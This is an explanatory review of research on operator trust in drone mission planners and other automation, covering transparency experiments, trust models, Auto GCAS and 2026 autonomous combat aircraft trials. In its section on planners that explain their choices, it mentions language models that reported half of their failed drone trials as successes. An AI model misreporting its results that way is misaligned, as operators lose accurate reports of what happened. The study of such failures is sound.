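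The workload ratings suggest that a planner adds work for operators when nothing goes wrong. Operators have to check a plan they did not make themselves. One participant said, "I would watch the next allocation from the corner of my eye". Some pinned one drone, disliked where the software then sent the others, and ended up moving those by hand too. With drop-outs, participants rated shared allocation only about one point easier than manual allocation.

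Participants also worked around the planner's limits. Some sent two drones to an important area so that if one dropped out, the software would pass its task to the other. Nobody had programmed this tactic, which depended on a person expecting trouble and working out how the planner would respond.

Pairs with shared allocation spent less time planning together before launch. Operators who have thought less about the mission beforehand may find it harder to judge a new plan later, though the study did not test this. Performance also declined over the four missions, and Ramchurn and colleagues suspect fatigue. If 40 minutes of flying is enough to tire people, a search that lasts all night could tire them much more.

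### Changing trust before the mission

If operators intervene too little, lowering their trust beforehand might help. Clare tested this with 48 people by priming them, which means influencing their expectations before they started. After training, 16 participants read six favourable comments from earlier users of the planner, 16 read six unfavourable ones, and 16 read nothing. All the comments were real. Each person then flew two 20-minute missions and rated their trust in the planner every two minutes.

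Clare's computer model of how trust affects performance predicted that unfavourable comments would raise the area covered to 68.6%, compared with 62.7% for no comments and 60.3% for favourable ones. The reasoning was that the planner is decent but imperfect, so people who trust it less will correct it more often.

Favourable comments raised trust before the mission by about 14% compared with the group that read nothing, but unfavourable comments did not significantly lower it. By the end of the experiment, the groups no longer differed in trust. Across all 48 people, the comments made no detectable difference to the area covered.

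*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2015) reports an effect of priming only among people who often play video games. These gamers tended to trust the planner too much, and those primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. In Clare's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, the five gamers who had read unfavourable comments covered 66.0% of the area on average, while the six who had read favourable ones covered 59.6%.

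That comparison involves 11 people, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the comments had no effect. Clare also decided to analyse the gamers separately after seeing other results, and analysing enough subgroups will usually produce a difference by chance. The 10% figure also doesn't show that lowering trust is better than leaving it alone, because neither group differed significantly from the seven gamers who read no comments.

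The gamers' behaviour gives the result some support. Those who had read unfavourable comments reviewed plans more often, spent less time on each and added more search tasks, without being busier overall. If search tasks are the main thing people add in this simulator, these gamers should have covered more area.

The unfavourable comments may also have led to more mistaken strikes. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator mistakenly destroyed a target that was friendly or that the orders at the time forbade attacking. Eleven of these missions came from the group that had read unfavourable comments, which was 34% of that group's missions, compared with 5% for everyone else. Clare thinks these operators probably had less attention to spare and misread or missed an order, since they were also slower to answer some text messages. Each person flew twice, so as few as six people could account for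 all eleven missions. Even so, the result is a serious warning that an organisation that lowers its operators' trust to make them intervene more might get more wrongful strikes as well as better searches.

In the same experiment, Clare tried a second way of pushing people to do more. A graph on the screen compared the operator's progress with a line described as the average of previous users. The line ended at 53.2% of the area for half the participants and at 76.6% for the other half. The higher line did not lead to better searches. Operators who saw it were 30% less confident afterwards, and one stopped looking at the graph. Among them, 79% wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those who saw the lower line.

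Starting with the right level of trust may matter more than these attempts to adjust it. In the 17 best missions, operators covered 75.6% of the area on average. They began with fairly low trust in the planner and kept it there. In the 15 worst missions, which averaged 49.6%, operators began with more trust and lost it during the mission. Clare interprets this to mean that they understood the planner's limits too late to recover.

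42% of the participants said that their trust had fallen during the missions, and 17% said that it had risen. Several lost trust when the planner failed to assign a task or sent a vehicle somewhere unexpected, even though there may have been a good reason, such as fuel. Another participant relied on the planner when a lot was happening because "it was easier to just trust" it.

### Gamers and people with military experience

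In the 2010 experiment, gamers worked more with the planner and did better, but the priming experiment suggests that gamers trust it too much. These results are compatible because the experiments exposed different faults. Most people in the 2010 experiment ignored the planner's prompts, so being willing to work with it was an advantage. That willingness became a drawback in the priming experiment, where gamers who had read praise for the planner seem to have left it alone too much. The nine successful operators of 2010 avoided both faults because they reviewed plans when prompted and changed about a third of them.

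Gaming experience is a poor basis for choosing operators. Among Clare's 48 participants, how often people played video games had almost no correlation with the area they covered (0.008, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Gamers were less busy and slightly better at keeping track of targets, probably because they used the screen faster. An employer would learn more from watching candidates handle a few good and bad proposals.

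There is less evidence on military experience. Participants with military experience in the 2010 experiment had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, and Cummings, Clare and Hart associate such attitudes with poor performance. In Clare's experiment, the five people with past or current military service gave the planner an average trust score of 0.8 on a scale from −28 to 44, compared with 14.3 for the civilians. With only five people, the difference could be due to chance. Clare suggests that military personnel may be more sceptical because they know how serious the consequences of a wrong decision can be, or because they have seen automation fail. Clare also notes that military experience made no difference to performance or workload in the 2010 experiment, so sceptical operators do not necessarily perform worse.

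This scepticism matters because the participants were mostly students and young researchers, with some cadets and serving officers. They flew short missions in which mistakes had no real consequences. The FleetScape study of 2026 did use experienced drone pilots, but their drones chose their own routes, so it offers little evidence of how professionals respond to a proposed plan. The OPS-USERS experiments also never planted bad plans among the good ones, so they can show how often people edited a proposal but not how often they caught a bad one.

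## Explaining a new plan and measuring the operator's trust

The OPS-USERS experiments did not establish how often operators catch a bad plan. Other laboratories have deliberately given people bad plans, mainly to test whether they judge a plan more accurately when the software explains it. Researchers use the term "transparency" for how much the automation shows of its plan, its reasons and its expected results.

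### Three levels of explanation

Much of this work follows a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It borrows from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people first perceive what is around them, then understand what it means and predict what will happen next. The model has a matching level of information for each step: what the software is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen, including how uncertain that prediction is.

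Suppose drone B fails at minute 2 in the flooded valley, just after checking T2, and the planner gives its remaining house, T3, to drone C. The message to the fire commander could include any of these levels:

| Level | Message |
|---|---|
| 1. What | B has landed. C will check T3 after T4. |
| 2. Why | C can reach T3 five minutes sooner than A. |
| 3. What to expect | C should reach T3 at minute 8 in still air. If the wind down the valley is above 18 km/h, A would get there first. |

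With only the first line, the commander can check little more than which drone is going where. The second line shows that the planner compared only arrival times, so a commander who wants C to stay near the campsite can see that the planner did not take this into account. The third line adds a condition the commander can check. C would fly into the wind and A would fly with it, so in an 18 km/h wind both would arrive at about minute 10½. If the wind at the command post is clearly stronger than that, the commander has a good reason to send A instead.

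Chen and colleagues suggest showing some of this graphically, with larger icons for the vehicles that suit a task best and wider bands around a planned path when the aircraft may not keep to it. They also think an operator in a hurry may need only the first and third levels. Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had yet tested this.

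### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model as part of IMPACT, a US defence project on directing mixed groups of unmanned vehicles by calling plays. College students supervised the vehicles in a simulator. For each mission, the software recommended a first plan and a backup, and the student chose one. The first plan was wrong in three missions out of eight because it did not fit information from outside the software, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted.

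Every student did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the plan. The middle level added the reasons for it, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The highest level also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Bhaskara reports how often the students accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. The last two columns below follow from those rates and the mix of five good plans to three bad ones.

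| Information shown | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | All first plans accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

When they saw only the plan, the students rejected bad plans only slightly more than half the time. They were right slightly more often than the 62.5% they would have scored by always taking the first plan. Seeing reasons helped them judge both good and bad plans. Information about uncertainty made little difference to how they judged good plans but led them to reject many more bad ones, though they still accepted about one bad plan in five.

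The students accepted close to two thirds of the first plans throughout. Anyone who looked only at this rate would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

In this experiment, extra information increased neither workload nor decision time, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to increase workload. The students trusted the software's recommendations more at the highest level of transparency than at the lowest. Trust at the middle level did not differ significantly from either.

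The reasons and uncertainties on the screen were always accurate, which favoured explanations. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a planner gives a convincing reason based on an out-of-date map. The planner was also wrong three times in eight, which keeps people alert. If only one plan in 200 were bad, operators would probably catch a smaller share of the bad ones.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment in which participants defended a base with a mixed group of vehicles. More information again improved decisions and trust calibration without a significant rise in workload, but this time people took longer to decide. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the conditions somewhat differently but reports the same pattern.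 In the valley, ten extra seconds of reading would lower a house's value by less than 1%, a small loss if it avoids a bad plan. But if the planner asked for a decision every 30 seconds, the extra reading would take up a third of the operator's time.

Operators may not like the display that helps them most. Bhaskara reviews early results from Stowers's group in which participants rated the display that showed uncertainty as the least usable, although the researchers had not published full statistics.

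### Complacency and ambiguous details

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied complacency, which they measured as participants accepting recommendations they should have rejected. In their first experiment, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles, one of them a drone, through a simulated city. They also had to watch the cameras for threats and answer messages from headquarters.

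Software called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes to each person over three half-hour missions, and six of the suggestions were wrong. Participants could recognise these from headquarters' messages, which might report that a hazard on the original route had cleared. Three groups of 20 people saw different amounts of explanation:

| What RoboLeader's message contained | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 |
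|---|---|
| The recommendation only | 3.25 |
| The recommendation and a reason, such as dense fog | 1.14 |
| The recommendation, a reason and the age of the report, such as one hour | 2.65 |

Giving a reason of a few words cut the number of wrong acceptances by about two thirds, but adding the age of the report undid most of that gain. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and participants could not tell which from the message. The valley message about wind avoids this problem because it includes the condition under which the plan would be wrong. Participants also varied widely within each group. Eight accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had seen no reasons.

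In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the proposed route as well as the current one. Giving reasons now made little difference to complacency overall, perhaps because the map already provided much of the same information. But among participants who saw reasons, those whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency towards complacency did better than those with a high tendency. There was no such gap among those who saw only the recommendation. In the older experiment that surprised Lee and See, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected more failures than low scorers, so such a scale seems a doubtful way to choose operators.

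Information about uncertainty helped in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, while showing the age of a report did harm in Wright's. The most likely explanation is that some details help people choose between plans and others only give them more to interpret. An experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, is consistent with this. Participants watched a ground robot that accompanies soldiers, but had no plans to accept or reject. Showing them the robot's predictions improved their understanding of its reasoning and of what was likely to happen next, but not their awareness of its current status. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

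### Why higher trust alone is not success

Chen and colleagues reject the idea that an explanation succeeds if operators trust the planner more after reading it. They do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an unreliable planner ought to lower people's trust in that planner.

The trust scores from Wright's first experiment show that this measure can be misleading. Trust was lowest in the group that saw a reason without the age of the report, although that group made the fewest mistakes. Trust was highest in the group that also saw the age. These were the only two groups whose trust scores differed by a statistically significant amount. Choosing the display with the highest trust score would have led to more than twice as many wrong acceptances as choosing the one with the lowest.

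Chen and colleagues judge an operator's decision by whether the plan was good. Besides misuse and disuse, they count proper use (accepting a good plan) and proper disuse (rejecting a bad plan and correcting it). In the last case, the operator rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. The students in Mercado and colleagues' experiment could only replace a rejected plan with a backup plan, so the experiment provides little evidence about this mistake. A fire commander who stops C from going to T3, by contrast, still has to find another drone for the house.

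### Messages only when the plan has changed enough

A fleet that replans every few seconds cannot explain each change to its operator. Swaminathan, Ren and colleagues, in *Use of Simulated Mental Models and Real-time Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest sending a message only when the operator's picture of the mission is probably wrong. Their 2025 framework keeps an estimate of how long the operator expects the mission to take. At each step it compares this with the time the mission will really take, which is the time already flown plus the estimated time remaining:

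if |real time − expected time| > threshold, send a message and set expected time = real time

Suppose the commander expects C to finish at minute 8 and the threshold is two minutes. If the wind delays C by half a minute at a time, the software sends nothing for the first four delays. At the fifth, when the finish has slipped to minute 10½, it sends a message and records 10½ as the time the commander now expects.

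Swaminathan and colleagues ran the framework on two simulated maps, and it sent messages when the difference passed the threshold, as designed. They argue that this reduces workload and improves awareness, but no human operators took part, so these benefits are untested. They plan to compare the framework with one that reports every small deviation.

The total mission time omits much that an operator needs to know. If A and C swapped houses and still finished on time, the software would send no message, and the commander would be wrong about where both drones were going. When an order becomes impossible, the framework's planner searches for the plan that breaks it as little as possible, and an operator would want to know the order had been broken even if the finishing time stayed the same. The framework also has five measures of the difference between expected and real times, and one of them,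 correlation, would not detect a constant delay.

The framework also assumes that the operator takes in every message. If a message arrives while the commander is talking on the radio, the software updates its estimate of what the commander expects, but the commander's actual expectations may not change.

### Planners that can explain their choices

A useful explanation has to match how the planner produced the plan. Bidding makes this fairly easy for a single task, because the bids show that C won T3 by bidding 66 points against A's 51. A planner trained by reinforcement learning may choose using a neural network with no readable steps, and an explanation written afterwards may not match how the network made the choice.

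In *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) propose a drone-swarm planner that uses if-then rules. One rule might postpone a task if its risk is high and its priority is low. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A battery at 70%, for example, might count as mostly "sufficient" and slightly "limited". The planner combines all the rules that apply and uses them to explain in plain language why it changed the plan.

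Reinforcement learning then improves the planner by adjusting its numbers, such as the charge at which a battery starts to count as limited, but it can't rewrite the rules. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this can still make the planner harder to understand. If training moved the boundary for "limited" to 80%, the explanation would read the same, but the word would no longer mean what an operator expects.

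They have not yet tested the planner but intend to do so in simulated search and rescue with operators of varying experience. Their search of one database for work published from 2018 to 2025 returned 127 results, only eight of which examined explainable decision-making for drone swarms.

Language models could also write the messages. Swaminathan and colleagues list this as future work and suggest adapting the wording to each operator's experience. But the software would have to check each message against the flight data, because language models in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests reported half of their failed drone trials as successes.

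### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In a study by Mercado and colleagues, students rated their trust in how the software analysed information separately from their trust in how it chose a plan. Transparency affected their trust in the choice but not in the analysis, a difference that a single overall score could have hidden. A questionnaire given after the mission can miss that trust collapsed halfway through, but asking questions during the mission interrupts the operator.

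Researchers can also count takeovers and rejected plans without questioning operators, but these counts measure reliance, not trust. A commander who overrules the planner because it lacks one fact may still trust it in general.

Eye trackers can record gaze and pupil size continuously without interrupting the operator. Wright and colleagues used them to measure workload, not trust. Even workload is difficult to measure this way, because pupils also react to light and viewing angle, and a long stare can mean either hard thinking or daydreaming. Trust is harder still to infer, since an operator who rarely looks at the planner's window may trust the planner or may simply be busy elsewhere. Gaze data is probably most useful when combined with the operator's decisions, because accepting a bad plan without looking at the warning is a different mistake from reading the warning and misjudging it.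 Other bodily signals, such as heart rate, are also hard to interpret as trust because stress and effort change them too.

### Estimating trust during a mission

If software could estimate trust from events in the mission, it would not have to keep asking. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use an equation that, in its simplest form, is

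next trust = a × current trust + b × performance + g

Trust runs from 0 to 100. Performance is positive when the robots have recently done better than a benchmark based on their results so far, and negative when they have done worse. The number a sets how much of the current trust carries over, b sets how strongly performance affects trust, and g is a constant that raises or lowers trust.

The equation has one set of numbers for good spells and another for bad ones, because many people lose trust faster than they gain it. Take an operator whose trust is 60. With a = 0.9, b = 20 and g = 5 in bad spells, a performance of −0.5 lowers trust to 54 − 10 + 5 = 49. With a = 0.95, b = 8 and g = 3 in good spells, a performance of +0.5 raises it only to 57 + 4 + 3 = 64. (These values are invented for illustration.)

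To find realistic values, Williams and colleagues had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors in a 50 km by 50 km square. Participants chose how far apart the robots should spread. A wider formation moved faster but was worse at confirming survivors. Participants also did subtraction problems in a chat box. They filled in a 14-question trust questionnaire before each session, and during the session they reported whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The simulation paused if someone made no report for 45 seconds.

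The researchers fitted the equation to each person's first session and used it to predict the second. They also sorted people into three groups by how their trust carried over in good and bad spells. About 59% were "ambivalent", meaning their trust carried over to a broadly similar degree in both. Another 33% were "pessimistic", losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly, and 8%, or about four people, were "optimistic", showing the opposite pattern.

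A single equation for everybody had larger worst-case errors than equations fitted to individuals. Surprisingly, the equations for the pessimistic and optimistic groups had smaller worst-case errors than the individual ones. Williams and colleagues think the individual equations fitted one session too closely, because people responded differently in the second. This is plausible, but if the researchers tested each group's equation only on its own members, the comparison favours small groups, because the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among about fifty.

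For the pessimistic group, the fitted b is negative in both good and bad spells, so taken literally, these people trusted the robots slightly less when the search went better. It seems more likely that the equation fits the general drift of their trust without showing what caused it.

Such models can therefore track a person's reported trust through a short, familiar task, especially once the person's group is known. The experiment doesn't show that the models can predict trust in a different mission or whether an operator will accept the next plan.

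These estimates also cannot show whether trust is justified. The same trust score may be right over open water and far too high near the cliffs. Williams and colleagues want future robots to use such estimates to guide the operator's trust towards an appropriate level. To do that safely, the software would also need an estimate of its own reliability in the current situation. Otherwise it might reassure an operator whose trust was falling because the plan was failing.

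## Why pilots and commanders accept or refuse autonomy in danger

The volunteers who rated their trust during a simulated search risked only a poor result. In a real aircraft, a pilot can die by relying on automation that fails or by refusing automation that would have worked. Researchers have studied one such system, which takes control from US fighter pilots, first in test flights and then in everyday use.

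### A system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. It is a form of run-time assurance that monitors a human pilot instead of a planner. Pilots can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from the g-forces of a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, and F-16s have carried it since late 2014.

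The software predicts whether the aircraft can still clear the ground, using its position, its performance and a stored terrain map. When almost no time is left to avoid a crash, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it or switch it off.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain that warnings are prone to false alarms, that an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them, and that a conscious one may misread them or pull up badly. Automatic recovery avoids these problems, but it cannot protect pilots who dislike it and turn it off.

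The designers therefore ranked three rules, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision came last because most pilots would soon have turned off a system that interrupted them during combat or training.

To find out how late Auto GCAS should act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Engineers used the results to set a "nuisance budget" of 1.5 seconds, which means that Auto GCAS takes control 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a full recovery would clear the ground. Pilots interviewed by Koltai, Ho and colleagues for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* said that the system does not act sooner than they would.

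Earlier designs used height above the ground, which works less well than time. Suppose a fighter is diving at 200 metres per second with its wings already level. In a 30-degree dive, it loses about 134 metres during a 5 g pull-up and another 150 during the 1.5 seconds, so the system acts at about 285 metres. In a 60-degree dive, the system has to act at about 740 metres. Both figures ignore the time needed to build up to 5 g. If the system always acted at 740 metres, it would take control in the shallower dive about six seconds before the last possible moment, and pilots would regard that as a false alarm.

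Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots with a median of two and a half years' experience with the system. Most were comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, where the computer acts and then reports to the operator. That is surprising, because pilots are trained to rely on themselves. They probably accepted it because the system takes over for a few seconds, when they have no better option. They had also worked on its development, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them unusually favourable.

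Eleven of the pilots graphed their trust against what they thought the system could do. They tended to start with too little trust and end slightly below the ideal line. But there were also signs of too much trust. Three of the 15 said that having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one described flying lower and more comfortably because of it, which uses up the safety margin that the system adds.

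The same concern led pilots to disagree about the display. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display and meet when the system takes over. They make the takeover predictable and give the pilot a chance to pull up first, but they also show exactly how much lower the pilot can go. Pilots from developmental testing typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those from operational testing wanted them on.

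### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

Operational pilots were less welcoming at first. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on aviation safety, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to a system that had been in development since at least 1983. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed about 500 F-16 pilots to see how opinions changed. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

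| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust in Auto GCAS | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Pilots for whom the system had acted | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), and early errors had left them unsure of it. Some units flew with it switched off, or turned it off for formation flights and for close inspections of another aircraft's damage. Very few pilots had experienced it taking control, so most opinions rested on what others had told them. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) therefore covered stories and reputation in its first-year interviews, as well as how easy the system was to understand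 and use.

The most influential story was about a student pilot who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The aircraft was heading for the ground when Auto GCAS rolled it upright and pulled up, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. The head-up display recorded it all. Lyons calls the video a tipping point in the second year and says it had become "kind of legendary" by the third.

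The study can't show how much of the rise in trust came from the video, because other things changed over the same three years. Engineers used the pilots' comments to improve the system, squadrons added it to their training, and more pilots experienced a real activation. Instructors also had pilots practise with a related function that flies a similar recovery when the pilot asks for it. The number of survey responses fell by almost half, and the pilots who still answered in the third year may have been the more interested ones. The rise in trust was probably real, though, since both the surveys and the interviews found it.

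Even in the third year, about two thirds of the pilots had never had the system activate, so their trust still rested mainly on training and other people's accounts. Those accounts were true and the system worked, so high trust was appropriate. But a good video of an unreliable system could have led pilots to trust it just as much.

Pilots who thought the system was useful also tended to use it. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) found a strong link between the two in answers from 142 F-16 pilots, probably from the first-year survey. It also found a medium-sized link between ease of use and perceived usefulness. It is uncertain whether perceived usefulness led to use or the reverse, because pilots who leave a system on have more chance to find out that it is useful.

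### How many aircraft and pilots it has saved

Published counts of Auto GCAS saves differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) also gives 11 aircraft but quotes an official who says 15 people are alive because of the system. The total may be higher by now. Each count depends on judging that the pilot would not have recovered unaided, which is easy for an unconscious student but harder for someone who had already started to pull up.

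Saving about a dozen aircraft is still a strong record for a software update, and the testing behind it was thorough. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If the true failure rate had been one in 500, a run like that would have happened only about 4% of the time. The often-quoted figure that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is a design estimate based on past accidents, not a success rate measured in service.

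### Why acceptance may not carry over to a planner

Auto GCAS only keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground, and pilots agree about when it should act. A mission planner, however, has to choose between goals that people rank differently. For example, two fire commanders may well disagree about whether a drone should leave a campsite to check a roof.

Pilots accepted Auto GCAS because it intervenes only when almost no other option remains, but this rule is also of little use to a planner. A planner that followed it would reassign the drones only when their batteries were nearly empty, when replanning can help least. It has to propose changes early, while the operator can still see reasonable alternatives, so it will seem to interfere more often.

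A planner also makes far more decisions. A planner that proposes a change every 30 seconds makes 240 proposals in a two-hour search. If 1% of them are bad, the operator sees two or three bad plans per flight on average. The planner's successes are also hard to see, because nobody can film what would have happened under the plan that the commander rejected, whereas a video can show an aircraft missing the ground.

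Pilots distinguish between a system that prevents collisions and an autonomous wingman, which has wider authority. Interviewers asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots what would stop them from trusting future versions of each. For a system that would prevent mid-air collisions, they worried mostly about reliability and interference. For the wingman, they also worried about extra workload, its ability to adapt to new situations and the lack of a human decision-maker on board. Some of them spoke well of Auto GCAS in the same interviews, but their good experience with it had not removed their doubts about the wingman.

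### Trust aboard an optionally piloted aircraft

Software that flies an aircraft from one airport to another is closer to a mission planner, because it controls the whole flight. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how crews' trust changed aboard such an aircraft. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted its autonomy software to a small two-seat aeroplane. In some tests, a safety pilot on board could disconnect the software at any time, and in others a pilot supervised from the ground. The campaign ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced about 200 hours of data.

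Two test pilots and three engineers later watched the cockpit videos alongside the flight data and estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated a threshold, meaning how much trust they had needed in order to leave the software in control. In this model,

the pilot takes over when threshold > trust

In a hypothetical flight, a pilot's trust in the software stays at 0.7 throughout, but the trust needed to leave it in control is 0.2 on the taxiway, 0.5 in the cruise and 0.8 on landing. The pilot will take over for the landing even though the software has done nothing wrong. Someone who only counted takeovers would wrongly conclude that trust had fallen during landing.

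In the real tests, the threshold was lowest during taxiing, when everything happens slowly. Pilots sometimes took over anyway because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. The engineers did not object to this, since they saw the system working as they had designed it.

During take-off, the threshold rose with speed, and the pilot kept a hand over the disconnect switch until the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. If the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, the pilot trusted the software less, even when the movement was safe. During the cruise, the software held course more precisely and flew more smoothly than the test pilot, and trust rose slowly. The threshold was highest during landing.

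One type of test was an exception to this pattern. In it, the pilot or the software rocks the aircraft back and forth at different speeds to measure how it responds. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the software flew it, although they knew the software had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss of control and the physical stress of the motion lowered the pilots' trust. If so, better reliability figures would not have persuaded them.

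The trust curves are weak evidence. Participants produced them afterwards, partly by looking at when they had disconnected the software, so we would expect the curves to cross at those moments. The study had only five participants, and several of its authors work for Ribbit. The pilot's hand position and the takeovers are firmer evidence because cameras and instruments recorded them at the time. These records suggest that acceptance varies with the phase of the mission.

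### What ACE measured in air combat

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) used dogfighting to study trust in combat autonomy. According to DARPA's *ACE*, it aimed to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust. Calibrating trust is compatible with increasing it only if people trust the software too little.

The best-known tests used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. Defense One (2024) reports that the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that in the last month it fought a simulated dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place.

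Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials called the results impressive but would not disclose how often the AI won, citing national security. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely. The flights support that more modest claim. They are weaker evidence of trust, because a pilot who never presses the switch may be completely at ease or may, like the Ribbit test pilots, be keeping a hand just above it.

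Smith and Schnell (2026) measured pilots' responses more directly in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which was partly funded by ACE. They recorded pilots' gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust during live combat manoeuvres. The experiment simulated an autonomous agent in control of the aircraft while the pilots worked on other combat tasks. When a system helped the pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and those tasks, their performance and trust rose and their workload fell.

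This matters for anyone supervising drones, because the usual difficulty is monitoring the automation while doing something else. The gain in performance is more convincing than the gain in trust, because more trust is good only if the autonomy was reliable enough to justify it.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2026

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that will fly with crewed fighters. The fighter pilot is meant to give them goals and let them fly themselves. The two prototypes are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril.

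In February 2026, the YFQ-42A flew what its maker, GA-ASI (2026), called its first semi-autonomous mission, using mission software from Collins Aerospace. Two months later, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in California. Nobody was hurt, and a safety review reportedly traced the crash to an autopilot error in calculating the aircraft's weight and balance. The error was in the innermost control loop, not the mission-planning software, but pilots who hear only that an autonomous wingman crashed may not make that distinction.

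Both types flew beside crewed fighters during the summer. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, notes that the fighters did not yet control the drones on those flights. The flights showed that the aircraft could share the same airspace safely, which pilots would want to know before accepting anything more.

The first test of the command relationship came in early October, when an F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, said that the flight "shows the power of crewed-uncrewed teaming". It showed that a pilot in a fighter cockpit can direct a drone without steering it. Determining whether this gives an advantage would require a comparison with the same mission flown another way. The flight also did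 not test the hardest part of supervising a fleet, which is allocating and reallocating tasks among drones, because it involved only one.

*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November, Shield AI's Hivemind software enabled several of the drones to fly in formation and carry out air-combat tactics. This is progress towards a team of aircraft, but in a fight a pilot would have to trust the drones to divide the work again after one drops out, which is a different task from holding a formation.

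The Air Force also planned to bring the drones into Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, describes it as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. An exercise can reveal more about acceptance than a demonstration because crews have other work to do and can choose to ignore the drones. It would be useful to measure how often crews ignore the drones and how often they correct a drone's decision.

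Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes a simulator experiment by Lyons and others with 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot watched four simulated CCAs in six scenarios, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone for a strike. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable. This raised the pilots' workload, but they kept trusting the reliable drones, although earlier laboratory work had suggested that one unreliable machine lowers trust in all the others.

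That result may depend on the drones' faults being independent. If all four ran the same software, a pilot who saw one make a strange decision would have good reason to doubt the other three. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities made no clear difference to the pilots' trust. Lyons warned against relying on one small study.

### Ukraine and the emergency services

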